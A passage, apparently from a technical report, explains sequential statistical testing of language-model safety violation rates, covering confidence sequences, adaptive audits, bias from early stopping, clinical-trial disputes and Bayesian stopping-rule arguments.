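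Betting-based sequences use the lower variation. For each candidate rate m, the evaluator keeps a running score and multiplies it by 1 + λ(x − m) after each answer, where x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe answer, and λ is a bet chosen before the answer arrives. The interval contains every candidate whose score has stayed below 20. The hand-built score is one of these scores, with m = 0.05 and λ = −0.842.

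Suppose the team sees 20 violations in 1,000 prompts. The upper limit is 6.3% for the fixed Hoeffding interval and 11.5% for the simple confidence sequence. Testing each candidate rate with a bet that the true rate is a fifth of it rules out everything above 4.4%. This is the only one of the three limits below 5%, though it is slightly lower partly because it is one-sided. An exact one-sided bound for a test fixed at 1,000 prompts would be about 2.9%, so allowing early looks still loosens the bound.

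In Asiaee's experiments, betting-based sequences similarly cut the number of tests needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding version. Those experiments checked explanations of how small neural networks work. Most scores were presumably close to one end of the scale, so the gain would be much smaller for a violation rate near 50%.

A credible interval, such as the one in Pilditch's optstop, carries no guarantee about how often a stopping rule would err in repeated use.

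The methods differ mainly in how much the team has to settle before testing.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | Number of prompts, cut-off | Nothing |
| Wald's test | Two rates, two error probabilities | Number of prompts |
| Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming | Number and spacing of looks, cut-offs | Which planned look ends the test |
| Lan–DeMets | Total prompts, spending function | Timing of looks, if chosen without regard to results |
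| E-process | Hypothesis, error probability, a rule for each bet | When and why to stop |
| Confidence sequence | Error probability, construction | When and why to stop, and which limit to compare with |

### Auditing with a few dozen cases

Several papers from 2026 apply these tools to language models. Zhou and colleagues start from the observation that developers often check a system with just 10 to 50 test cases and choose the next case after seeing the last result.

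An audit this small can't show that a violation rate is under 5%. After 50 safe answers in a row, the hand-built score is only 7.9, and a fixed test would need 59 such answers. But the audit can detect a rate far above 5%. If an auditor suspects that a certain kind of request produces violations a quarter of the time, a suitable score is multiplied by 5 (0.25/0.05) for each violation. Two violations in the first two answers raise it to 25, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the rate for such requests is 5% or less.

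An auditor who hunts for weak spots also gets a poor estimate of the average rate, because the cases aren't typical. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two other hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below a chosen threshold. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's way of searching will find such a group within a set budget of cases. Rejecting the model's null means the model has failed, while rejecting the auditor's null means it has passed this particular audit.

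They tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated answers and a weakness planted in chemistry. Each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor given the location of the weakness could sometimes prove it in 15 to 25 questions. One that had to learn where to look took longer, but it did much better than auditors following a sampling plan fixed at the start. A second experiment used a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes, whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the low-accuracy categories.

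Passes were less reassuring, because auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a planted weakness. These passes were statistically correct, since the models had survived those audits, but the audits were poor. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass is evidence about the model as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any existing weakness. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the search budget is used up.

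Asiaee offers a way to search for failures and still estimate the average. The evaluator draws some cases from the ordinary population and others from suspected trouble spots, then weights each result to correct for how likely the evaluator was to pick that case. If half the draws go to trouble spots, the largest possible weight is 2 and the simple confidence sequence becomes twice as wide, with a half-width of 0.19 at 1,000 prompts. Betting-based versions also reduce this extra width.

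### Choosing which questions to ask

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to reach a precise score with fewer questions. They use the records of earlier models to predict which benchmark questions a new model will get right, choose questions that should shrink the confidence sequence fastest, and stop when it is narrow enough. They tested this with 500 questions and five kinds of simulated model, some similar to the earlier models and some not.

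Picking questions uniformly at random was often as good as using the more sophisticated rules, and sometimes better. One reason is that when a rule almost never picks certain questions, they need very large weights when they are picked, so the bets used to compute the betting score have to be cautious. No rule was best in every setting. The paper is a preliminary version and its data are synthetic, but the result is useful to a safety team because uniform random sampling is also the easiest method to explain and check.

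*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger savings. A smaller "surrogate" model first gives a rough score to each question in a fixed pool. The method then evaluates real answers one at a time, more often choosing questions whose rough scores seem least certain. Each real result corrects the surrogate's error on that question. The method divides this correction by the probability of choosing the question, so answers that were less likely to be selected count for more, and the estimate at each step is right on average for the whole pool. A betting score turns these estimates into a confidence sequence.

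The paper first tests an earlier method, Cer-Eval, in a simulation that exposes its weakness: it uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate its interval. When testing stopped, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, while those of *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. A 95% interval should miss about 5% of the time, and Cer-Eval's excess is about what an uncorrected test produces when the results are checked several times.

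The target was an interval five percentage points wide on each of three standard benchmarks. The table gives the median number of answers evaluated, alongside the median for a basic betting method that chooses questions at random.

| Benchmark | Basic betting method | *CELEUS* | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
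| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The method reduces how many answers need judging, but the tested model still has to answer every question in the pool, because the method uses those answers to decide which ones to judge. The method suits safety tests in which people grade the responses, but it helps less when running the model is the main expense.

The one safety experiment in *CELEUS* measured toxicity in a Qwen model's continuations of 99,442 prompts. The paper's method needed a median of 529 evaluations, compared with 745.5 for the basic method. This comparison somewhat favors the paper's method, because the researchers chose one of its settings by trying five values on the same data. The average toxicity score was 4.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the final interval was five points wide. An interval that wide around 4.7 probably wouldn't show whether a model meets a limit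 of 5, so a real safety test would need a narrower interval and many more evaluations.

A confidence sequence should test every possible rate, but the software in both papers tests only a grid of values, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that their version is not strictly valid in general. The observed error rates were acceptable, but a team that plans to quote the guarantee should still check that its code preserves it. *CELEUS* describes a more cautious calculation that would.

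After a stop, the guarantee covers the interval but not the single best estimate. *CELEUS* notes that its estimate is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance, but may be biased when the sample size depends on the results.

### Which prompts the guarantee covers

All these guarantees apply to a particular population of prompts. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the population a claim is about from the one the evaluator samples. The two can differ, as long as the evaluator knows both and weights the results to correct for the difference. Without the weights, a valid confidence sequence describes only the sampled population.

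A fixed benchmark adds further uncertainty because its prompts are only a sample of the requests the model might receive. A team that tests every prompt in the pool knows the model's exact rate only for that pool. *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for this, by about half a percentage point either way for the 99,442 toxicity prompts. For a pool of 500 prompts, the same formula gives 6.6 points, and judging more answers from the pool doesn't reduce it. The correction also assumes that the pool is a random sample of the target population and that the model was final before the pool was drawn. A team that has used the same 500 prompts to guide training violates the second assumption and often the first.

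Setting separate limits for separate kinds of harm further increases the number of evaluations needed. Hait compares a single interval for the overall average with one made by combining simultaneous intervals for equally weighted categories into an average. With ten categories, the combined interval is at least 3.2 times as wide, and reaching a conclusion about the average takes roughly ten times as many evaluations. A team that only needs to judge the average should therefore sample from the whole mixture and track a single score.

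If a release requires every category to meet its limit, the team can test each one at the full 5% level. A false release can happen only if a category over its limit passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

### A model that changes between looks

Testing checkpoints is different because the run can end at any checkpoint that passes. The guarantee for an e-process or a confidence sequence applies to a fixed rate, but training changes the rate.

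Suppose a team keeps a single score through a training run. The first checkpoint gives 60 safe answers and the second gives 13, so the score passes 20. The arithmetic is still valid, but it only rejects the hypothesis that both checkpoints had violation rates of 5% or more. The team may conclude that at least one checkpoint was under the limit, but not that the second one was. The second is the one it is about to keep, and 13 answers are very little evidence about it.

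The safest approach is to start a new score at 1 for every checkpoint. The team must then allow for the number of checkpoints. With 20, for example, it can give each a false-pass probability of 0.25%, which raises the pass mark from 20 to 400. A checkpoint that gives only safe answers then needs 146 of them to pass, instead of 73. In the earlier example of an unchanging 10% model, with 100 prompts per checkpoint, 69% of runs ended in a pass. None would pass under the stricter rule, because even 100 safe answers raise the score only to 62.

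If the team doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be, it can divide the 5% in the same way as the simple confidence sequence, giving smaller shares to later checkpoints. With no failures, the first checkpoint would then need 85 answers to pass, and the tenth would need 197. This is awkward because the team usually wants to release a later checkpoint. A team that expects to do so can reserve most of the 5% for the end of the run, if it decides this before training starts.

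The alternative is to make an assumption about how the rate changes, for example that it never rises during training. Evidence that any earlier checkpoint was under 5% would then also apply to the latest one, and a single running score would be enough. The relapse in OLMo 3 is a clear reason to doubt that assumption.

A weaker assumption is that the rate rises by no more than half a percentage point from one checkpoint to the next. If the team pools its answers from the last four checkpoints and rejects the hypothesis that all four had rates of 3% or more, it can conclude that at least one had a rate under 3%. The latest checkpoint is at most three steps after that one, so its rate is under 4.5%. This conclusion depends on the half-point limit, which has to come from other training runs. The sudden change in Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek run would have exceeded most limits a team could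 have set from that run's early checkpoints.

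## Estimating the violation rate after an early stop

A sequential test can have the error rate its designers intended and still give a biased estimate of the violation rate, because that error rate applies only to the pass-or-fail decision. The 300-prompt plan from the previous section, for example, passes a model that has at most one violation after 120 prompts or at most eight after 300. A model with a true violation rate of 5% passes 4.4% of the time, within the 5% allowed.

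Suppose the team uses this plan on a model with a true violation rate of 2%. About 31% of tests end at the first check, with an average measured rate of 0.59%. The other 69% continue to 300 prompts and average 2.25%. The average across all tests is 1.74%. Every early pass is a correct decision, since 2% is well under the limit, but the average measured rate in those tests is less than a third of the true rate.

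The overall shortfall of 0.26 percentage points is the unconditional bias, which is the average error across all possible outcomes of the test. Conditional bias is the average error among tests that ended in a particular way. Here it is −1.41 points for tests that stopped early and +0.25 points for those that continued. The −1.41 figure matters more to a team that has just stopped early than the overall bias does.

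### Wald's identity and the direction of the bias

Let N be the number of prompts when the test stops, S the number of violations by then, and p the true rate. Wald's identity says that

E[S] = p × E[N],

where E means the average over many repetitions of the test. To see why, consider the tenth prompt. The team uses it only if the test has not stopped by the ninth, so the decision depends entirely on earlier answers. Those answers carry no information about the tenth, which therefore has the usual probability p of being a violation. The same argument applies to every other prompt, and adding them up gives the identity. It holds for any stopping rule that uses only the answers so far, provided the average length of the test is finite.

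The reading at the stop is A = S/N, so S = A × N. The covariance of A and N, which is positive when high readings tend to go with long tests, is

Cov(A, N) = E[A × N] − E[A] × E[N] = p × E[N] − E[A] × E[N].

Dividing by E[N] and rearranging gives the bias:

E[A] − p = −Cov(A, N) / E[N].

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove this formula for a more general kind of experiment, which chooses among several data sources as results come in. In the two-check plan, tests use 245 prompts on average and the covariance is 0.63, so the bias is −0.63/245, or −0.26 percentage points.

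A favourable stop ends the test early when the reading is low. Shorter tests then tend to have lower readings, so the covariance between test length and reading is positive and the average reading is too low. An unfavourable stop ends the test early when the reading is high, which makes the average too high. If a team uses both rules, the covariance can be near zero even though the readings from tests stopped early under either rule are badly wrong. A precision rule such as optstop's also tends to stop at low readings when violations are rare.

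A stopping rule can bias the measured violation rate even if it doesn't use the running average. Shin and colleagues call a rule "optimistic" if improving any single result, with the others unchanged, can only make the stop earlier or leave it unchanged. They prove that all such rules bias the average in the favourable direction. A team that stops after 50 safe answers in a row is using an optimistic rule, so its measured violation rate will be too low on average.

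A team that has tested the same model many times can also use Wald's identity to correct the bias. The bias comes from averaging each test's violation rate, which gives a short test as much weight as a long one. Dividing total violations by total prompts instead gives an estimate that approaches the true rate as tests accumulate. In the two-check plan, tests average 4.9 violations and 245 prompts, which gives a rate of 2%.

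### Red-teaming until the first violation

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it can fail. A red team often stops as soon as an attack works. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. (Real attackers learn as they go, so their chances usually change.) If the first success comes on attempt N, the observed violation rate is 1/N.

The average number of attempts is 100, so one might expect the observed rate to average 1%. But the probability that the first success comes on attempt n is p(1 − p)^(n−1), and the average of 1/N is

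p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

which is 4.65% when p is 1%. Most of the excess comes from a few very short tests. One test in 100 succeeds on the first attempt and records a rate of 100%, which alone adds a full percentage point to the average. Tests that end within ten attempts make up less than a tenth of the total but contribute 2.9 of the 4.65 points.

A limit on the number of attempts can also mislead anyone who reads only the reports of successful attacks or only the reports of failed ones. If the team gives up after 100 attempts, about 37% of tests find nothing and record 0%, while the rest record an average of 7.0%, which is seven times the true rate. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) describes the same pattern for tests that stop when an average crosses an upper boundary or when they reach a fixed maximum length. The final average is too high overall, but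 too low among the tests that reach the maximum.

No clever formula can rescue the rate from a single first success. The only estimate that is unbiased for every value of p is 100% if the first attempt works and 0% otherwise, which is useless. The logarithm of the rate is easier to estimate. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) shows that if the first success comes on attempt K, then

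−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

is an unbiased estimate of the natural logarithm of p, and that no other formula based on K alone is unbiased for all p. A team comparing two models can subtract one such estimate from the other to get an unbiased estimate of the log of the ratio of their violation rates. It would need to repeat the test many times, since one estimate at a rate of 1% is typically off by a factor of about 3.5. Converting it back into a rate also makes it biased again.

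### Waiting for several violations

The better solution is to keep testing until the model has produced a number of violations chosen in advance. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested this kind of sampling for rare blood cells in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945). He pointed out that counting 1,000 cells would give results such as 20% ± 1.3 or 1% ± 0.31. The first is more precise than many purposes require, while the second is too rough to rule out 2%. Someone who doesn't know the frequency beforehand can't choose a suitable sample size, but can choose how many rare cells to find before stopping.

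If the team stops at the r-th violation, on attempt N, the obvious estimate r/N is again too high on average. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

is unbiased when r is at least 2. One way to remember it is that the last attempt had to be a violation, or the test would not have stopped there, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. The proof is short. The probability that the r-th violation comes on attempt n is

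C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r).

Multiplying the probability that violation r comes on attempt n by (r − 1)/(n − 1) gives p times the probability that violation r − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value of (r − 1)/(n − 1) is p.

For example, if the fifth violation comes on attempt 400, the obvious estimate is 5/400, or 1.25%, and Haldane's is 4/399, or 1.00%. His approximate variance formula gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points.

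*Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites the result that, for r of 3 or more, the mean squared error of Haldane's estimate divided by p² is always below 1/(r − 2). The table uses the square root of this limit and assumes a true rate of 1%.

| Violations before stopping (r) | Average of r/N | Average of Haldane's estimate | Typical error, relative to the true rate | Average number of attempts |
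|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65% | not available | – | 100 |
| 2 | 1.93% | 1% | no limit given | 200 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 1% | under 58% | 500 |
| 10 | 1.11% | 1% | under 36% | 1,000 |
| 27 | 1.04% | 1% | under 20% | 2,700 |

The error limit is the same whether the true rate is 10% or 0.01%, which is useful when nobody knows how rare failures are. But the test takes longer when violations are rarer. At a rate of 0.01%, waiting for five violations takes 50,000 attempts on average, and a team that stops before the fifth can no longer use the formula without modifying it.

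### Correcting a planned early stop

Most safety tests stop when results are good rather than after a set number of violations. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) reviews several corrections for this kind of stopping in clinical trials. The table applies these corrections to two possible results of the 300-prompt plan.

| Estimate | 1 violation in 120 (stopped at the check) | 6 violations in 300 (continued) |
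|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.83% | 2.00% |
| Whitehead's bias-adjusted | 1.06% | 2.24% |
| Median-unbiased | 1.39% | 2.33% |
| Rao–Blackwell | 0.83% | 2.40% |
| Conditional on when the test stopped | 100% | 1.71% |

John Whitehead's method (1986) subtracts the bias from the ordinary average. The bias depends on the unknown true rate, so the method finds the rate at which the average reading would equal the observed one. Under this plan, readings would average 0.83% if the true rate were 1.06%, so a reading of 0.83% gives an estimate of 1.06%. Some bias remains, but the total error is typically smaller than for the Rao–Blackwell estimate, particularly in small samples. The correction is modest for an early stop because it removes the average bias across early and late stops.

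A median-unbiased estimate aims to be too high as often as it is too low. The analyst ranks all possible results from most to least favourable, usually placing earlier passes ahead of later ones, then finds the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur half the time. Violations come in whole numbers, so an exactly even split between too high and too low is impossible here, and this version understates the true rate at most half the time. The ranking is partly a matter of choice, and a different ranking can change the estimate. Robertson and colleagues note as an important advantage that versions of this method exist for trials in which investigators make unplanned changes.

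For an early pass, though, a fixed test of 120 prompts with one violation would give the same median-unbiased estimate of 1.39%, so the stopping rule does not cause the increase from the observed 0.83%.

The Rao–Blackwell method starts with the violation rate in the first 120 prompts. This estimate is unbiased because every test runs at least that long, but it ignores later prompts. The method then averages this rate over all the orders in which the observed violations could have occurred without changing when the test stopped. With six violations in 300 prompts, this excludes any order with fewer than two violations among the first 120, since the test would have ended there. The remaining orders have more of the violations early, which raises the estimate from 2% to 2.40%.

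The result is exactly unbiased overall, but this doesn't help a team that passes early. When the true rate is 2%, the method leaves early readings unchanged, at an average of 0.59%, and offsets them by raising later readings to an average of 2.62%.

Conditional estimates account for early stops directly. James Troendle and Kai Yu's method (1999) estimates the true rate as the one at which tests that stopped at the same point would average the observed reading. It works reasonably well for the test that continued. It fails completely for the test that stopped at 120 prompts, because tests that stop there have either no violations or one, and their average approaches one only as the true rate approaches 100%. A plan with more possible results at the first check would give less absurd estimates. But Robertson and colleagues report a similar difficulty in trials that adjust their sample size,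 where results close to a boundary can make corrected estimates unreasonably extreme.

Conditional estimates also tend to be less precise. An early pass is evidence of a low violation rate, and conditioning on it discards that evidence.

If the first 120 prompts produce no violations, all these estimates are 0% except the median-unbiased one, which is 0.58%. An upper confidence limit is then more useful than any single estimate. Ordinary confidence intervals also need correction, because stopping changes both the average and the spread of the standardised error. *Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* describes Michael Woodroofe's method of adjusting for both. The confidence sequences in the previous section don't need this correction, but they are wider.

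A team that stops early can get a much better estimate by running another batch of a fixed size. Suppose it runs 180 more prompts after the early pass and sees four violations. The new batch alone gives an estimate of 2.22%, which is unbiased even given the early stop. Pooling the two batches gives 5/300, or 1.67%, but brings back some of the bias. A conditional version of the Rao–Blackwell method uses both batches without bias and gives 2.35%.

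All of these corrections except the fresh batch need a stopping rule that someone can write down. If the team stopped because the results looked good enough, nobody can calculate how often it would have stopped at other results.

### One trial with several answers

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) compares the methods on MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. At the interim analysis, 27 of 101 patients taking the extract had relief, compared with 12 of 97 taking a placebo. The test statistic was 2.54, below the stopping boundary of 2.80, so the trial continued. At the end, 42 of 143 patients taking the extract had relief, compared with 21 of 134 taking the placebo. The ordinary estimate of the extract's effect was therefore a 13.7 percentage point increase in the share of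 patients with relief.

The unconditional corrections reduce the estimate slightly, to between 12.8 and 13.4 points, while the conditional ones raise it to 17.2 or 19.1 points. The directions differ because a trial that can stop early for benefit overestimates the benefit on average, but underestimates it when the trial doesn't stop early. The conditional estimates also have larger standard errors, about 7 points compared with 5.4.

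In the paper's simulations, the overall bias is small, but trials that stop early substantially overestimate the benefit. With a true benefit of 14 points, the ordinary estimate averages 14.4 across all trials, 19.7 in the 37% that stop at the interim analysis, and 11.3 in the rest. With a true benefit of 10 points, only 15% stop early, and their estimates average 18.8, nearly double the true benefit. Conditional bias tends to be larger when a trial stops on less information.

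Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimates, but say that statisticians have not agreed on this. They recommend choosing one corrected estimate before the trial and reporting it alongside the ordinary one, which is sensible when the possible estimates range from 12.8 to 19.1. They cite a review of 46 trials that stopped early under group-sequential designs, of which only three disclosed any correction for bias.

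Stopping early based on one outcome can also bias the estimates of other outcomes correlated with it. The US Food and Drug Administration warns about this in its guidance on adaptive trials. If a safety team measured harmful answers about weapons and about chemistry on the same prompts, stopping when the weapons rate was low would probably make the chemistry rate look too low as well.

### The dispute over trials stopped early for benefit

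The largest body of evidence on early stopping comes from medicine. The review *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* found implausibly large effects in such trials, especially those with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. It did not determine how large the true effects were.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because of favourable interim results with 424 matched trials that had not, covering 63 questions. Reviewers who had not seen the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it. They then divided the relative risk in the early-stopped trials by the relative risk in the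 matched trials.

The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the matched trials found that a treatment reduced risk by 20%, the early-stopped ones would typically report a reduction of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matched trials together showed no statistically significant benefit.

| Outcome events in the early-stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
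|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

About three quarters of the early-stopped trials had a formal stopping rule. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having such a rule made no significant difference to the exaggeration. This is expected, since stopping rules control false positives but do not correct the estimate.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that trials with large effects at the end usually also have large effects at the interim analysis, so they are the ones that stop early. Comparing them with the rest therefore compares high results with low ones, and would show a gap even if the trials as a whole were unbiased. Berry, Carlin and Connor likened it to assigning patients to treatment groups after seeing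 their outcomes.

The 2% model supports their objection. Early-stopped tests average 0.59% and continued ones 2.25%, a ratio of 0.26, even though every test has the same true rate and the team follows the plan exactly. This comparison slightly exaggerates the error in the early readings, because the continued tests are a little too high. Against the true rate, the ratio is 0.30, so the early readings are still far too low. The objection explains the gap, but a doctor or developer relying on one early-stopped result still has an estimate that probably makes the treatment or model look better than it is.

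Korn, Freidlin and Mooney questioned some of the matches. For one breast cancer drug, only one of the three comparison trials involved patients at the same stage of the disease, and its result agreed with those of the early-stopped trials. In a simulation Freidlin and Korn published in 2009, early-stopped results differed little from full results when the true effect was large. Bassler and colleagues replied that nobody knows beforehand whether the true effect is large. The figures for trials with more than 500 events suggest that stopping late causes much less bias, as theory predicts.

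The critics also warned against leaving early-stopped trials out of a pooled analysis. According to Robertson and colleagues, Manjula Schou and Ian Marschner found that excluding such trials causes substantial bias, while including them causes little. The same happens in the 300-prompt plan, where pooling every test gives 2% but pooling only those that continued gives 2.25%, because leaving out the tests that stopped early removes the most favourable results. In another study, Marschner and Schou reanalysed a heart attack trial that had not stopped early and concluded that its ordinary estimate may have made the treatment look less effective and less cost-effective than it was.

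In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori accepted that their main comparison was imperfect. They pointed to a second comparison in the original paper, which included the early-stopped trials in the pooled result and still gave a ratio of 0.85. They thought the right figure could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.85. They also doubted that pooling works as well in practice as in simulations, because journals prefer striking results and an apparent success can discourage researchers from running the later trials that would correct it.

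The last objection also matters for safety tests, because pooling corrects for early stops only if the pool includes the tests that continued and a favourable result doesn't prevent further testing. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to overestimate benefit, but thought that investigators should correct the estimate rather than avoid stopping. Continuing to give patients an inferior treatment to get a more precise estimate would be hard to justify. A developer has an easier choice because it can stop training and still retest the saved checkpoint.

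## Whether the stopping rule matters in Bayesian analysis

Most corrections for stopping early require a stopping rule that the team can state, and many teams have none. Bayesian analysis seems to avoid this problem. It starts with a prior, the probability of each possible violation rate before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. According to the stopping rule principle, the posterior doesn't depend on why the team stopped. Pilditch gives this as a key reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop, citing George Barnard's 1947 review of Wald's book and James Berger and Robert Wolpert's *The Likelihood Principle* (1988).

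The principle follows from a short calculation. Suppose a team sees s violations in n prompts and stops. If the true rate is p, the probability of getting those answers in that order and then stopping is

p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) × r,

where r is the probability that someone who has seen those answers continues up to prompt n and stops there. If the decision depends only on the recorded answers, r does not involve p. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by this expression and divides by the total over all rates. Since r multiplies every term, it cancels.

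In the earlier example, the fifth violation comes on attempt 400. The unbiased estimate of the violation rate is 1.25% if the team had planned to stop after 400 attempts, or 1.00% if it had planned to stop at the fifth violation. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the posterior average is 6/402, or 1.49%, under either plan.

The cancellation fails if the decision to stop uses information that isn't in the record. If an engineer ends a test because colleagues have privately found the model safe, an analysis that ignores the stop leaves out evidence about p.

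### Models that may retake the test

Suppose half of a developer's models have a true violation rate of 3% and the other half have a true rate of 10%. A model passes if it produces at most 5 violations in 100 prompts. Models with the 3% rate pass 92% of the time, and models with the 10% rate pass 5.8% of the time. If each model is tested once, 6% of those that pass have the 10% rate.

Now suppose the developer can retest a failed model on fresh prompts, up to 20 tests in all. (Retraining it after each failure would change the model and require a different calculation.) Nearly all the models with a 3% rate eventually pass, but so do 69% of those with a 10% rate. Among passing models, the share with a 10% rate rises to 0.69/1.69, or 41%.

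An analyst who hears only that a model passed, and assumes it took one test, will conclude that there is a 6% chance its violation rate is 10% rather than 3%. An analyst who sees every result avoids this mistake even without knowing the stopping rule. Suppose three tests of 100 prompts each gave 9, 11 and 5 violations. The last result alone favours a 3% rate by 3 to 1. Together, the three results show 25 violations in 300 prompts, which favours a 10% rate by about 13,000 to 1.

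Even the number of tests is informative.

| Test on which the model passed | Share of passing models | 10% models among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 8% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 89% |
| 4 or later | 31% | over 99% |

The analyst who sees every reading calculates a separate probability for each passing model, and these probabilities correctly average 41%. An analyst who sees only the final reading needs to know the stopping rule. If that reading is 5 violations, the probability that the model is a 10% model is 25% if the rule allowed only one test, but 79% if it allowed up to 20.

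*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if researchers judge the evidence by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. This is right if the researchers withhold only their stopping rule, but if they also withhold failed tests, the Bayes factor is calculated from incomplete data.

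### The dispute over error rates

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made a well-known case for the principle in 1963. Suppose two teams test the same model and get identical answers, but one fixed the number of prompts in advance and the other stopped when it liked the results. The teams differ only in what they would have done if the answers had been different. It seems odd for that to change what we can infer about the model from the answers they got.

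The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) that the stopping rule is more than a private intention, because it changes how well the test can detect an error. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), she argues that a claim has little support if the test would probably have supported it even if it were false. She quotes Edwards and colleagues' admission that a researcher who keeps applying an ordinary significance test will eventually reject a true hypothesis. She also thinks that people who audit AI systems already reason this way, for example when they object to a developer trying many measures of fairness and reporting only those on which its system does well.

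The statistician Peter Armitage had taken a similar position in a discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He agreed with Savage that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule. Savage counted this in favour of Bayesian methods, but Armitage said, "My own feeling goes the other way."

The two sides sometimes agree in practice. Suppose a team tests a model until all its answers together favour a 3% rate over a 10% rate by 20 to 1, and then passes it. A model with a true rate of 10% has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, because this Bayes factor is an e-process like the one built by hand earlier. This rule satisfies both Mayo, who demands a low error rate, and the Bayesians.

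But the guarantee depends on testing against one exact rate. Suppose the team compares a 1% rate with a mixture in which the true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The Bayes factor then passes 20 after 56 safe answers in a row. A model with a true rate of 5% gives 56 safe answers in a row 5.7% of the time, so its chance of a false pass is above one in 20 even before counting passes that include violations.

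Most safety limits are directional, since they concern only whether a rate is above or below a threshold. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, compare a test of an effect's direction with a test of whether there is any effect. If the true effect is zero, the directional Bayes factor fluctuates without settling, and a researcher can wait until it favours the preferred direction. The Bayes factor for whether there is any effect increasingly favours zero, so a researcher who waits for it to show an effect will probably never get that result.

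A safety team that uses a flat prior can face the directional problem. Suppose the team passes a model once the posterior probability that its violation rate is below 5% reaches 95%. The model can pass after 58 answers with no violations, or after 92 answers with one. If the team checks after every answer, a model with a true violation rate of exactly 5% has about a 12% chance of passing within 180 answers, and it is certain to pass eventually if the team keeps testing indefinitely.

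### Calibration across models and bias for one model

A Bayesian can accept that 12% figure and still defend the method. If the developer's models had rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, at least 95% of those that passed would be below the limit. The posterior would then be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the models it gives a 95% chance of being below 5% are below 5%. Very few models in such a population would have a rate just above the limit, but a real developer's models may well cluster near it, especially after training aimed at reaching it.

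In 2014, Jeffrey Rouder used simulation to test whether Bayesian odds stay calibrated when experiments stop early. He drew a true effect from the prior, then generated data until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or there were 25 observations. If the odds are calibrated, then among experiments that end with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should be true 3.5 times as often as the other. Rouder found that it was, with or without early stopping. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and extends his work, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves that calibration holds under any rule that is certain to stop eventually. Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014), who had criticised optional stopping, accepted that it leaves the meaning of a Bayes factor unchanged, but noted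 that it can still influence which data researchers collect.

Calibration doesn't make the estimate for each model unbiased. In the example with 3% and 10% models, the posterior average after one 100-prompt test is 3.7% for the typical 3% model and 9.3% for the typical 10% model. Each estimate moves towards the middle because the analyst can't be sure which kind of model was tested. The errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel across the two halves of the population. With retesting and a full record, the averages are 3.4% and 9.6%, and the errors still cancel.

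This cancellation requires a correct prior. Suppose nine in ten models have a 10% rate, but the analyst assumes half do. After one test each, 36% of the passing models are 10% models, but the analyst gives each passing model, on average, only a 10% probability of being one. With retesting and a full record, the true share is 86% and the analyst's average is 80%. The extra readings make the prior less important here.

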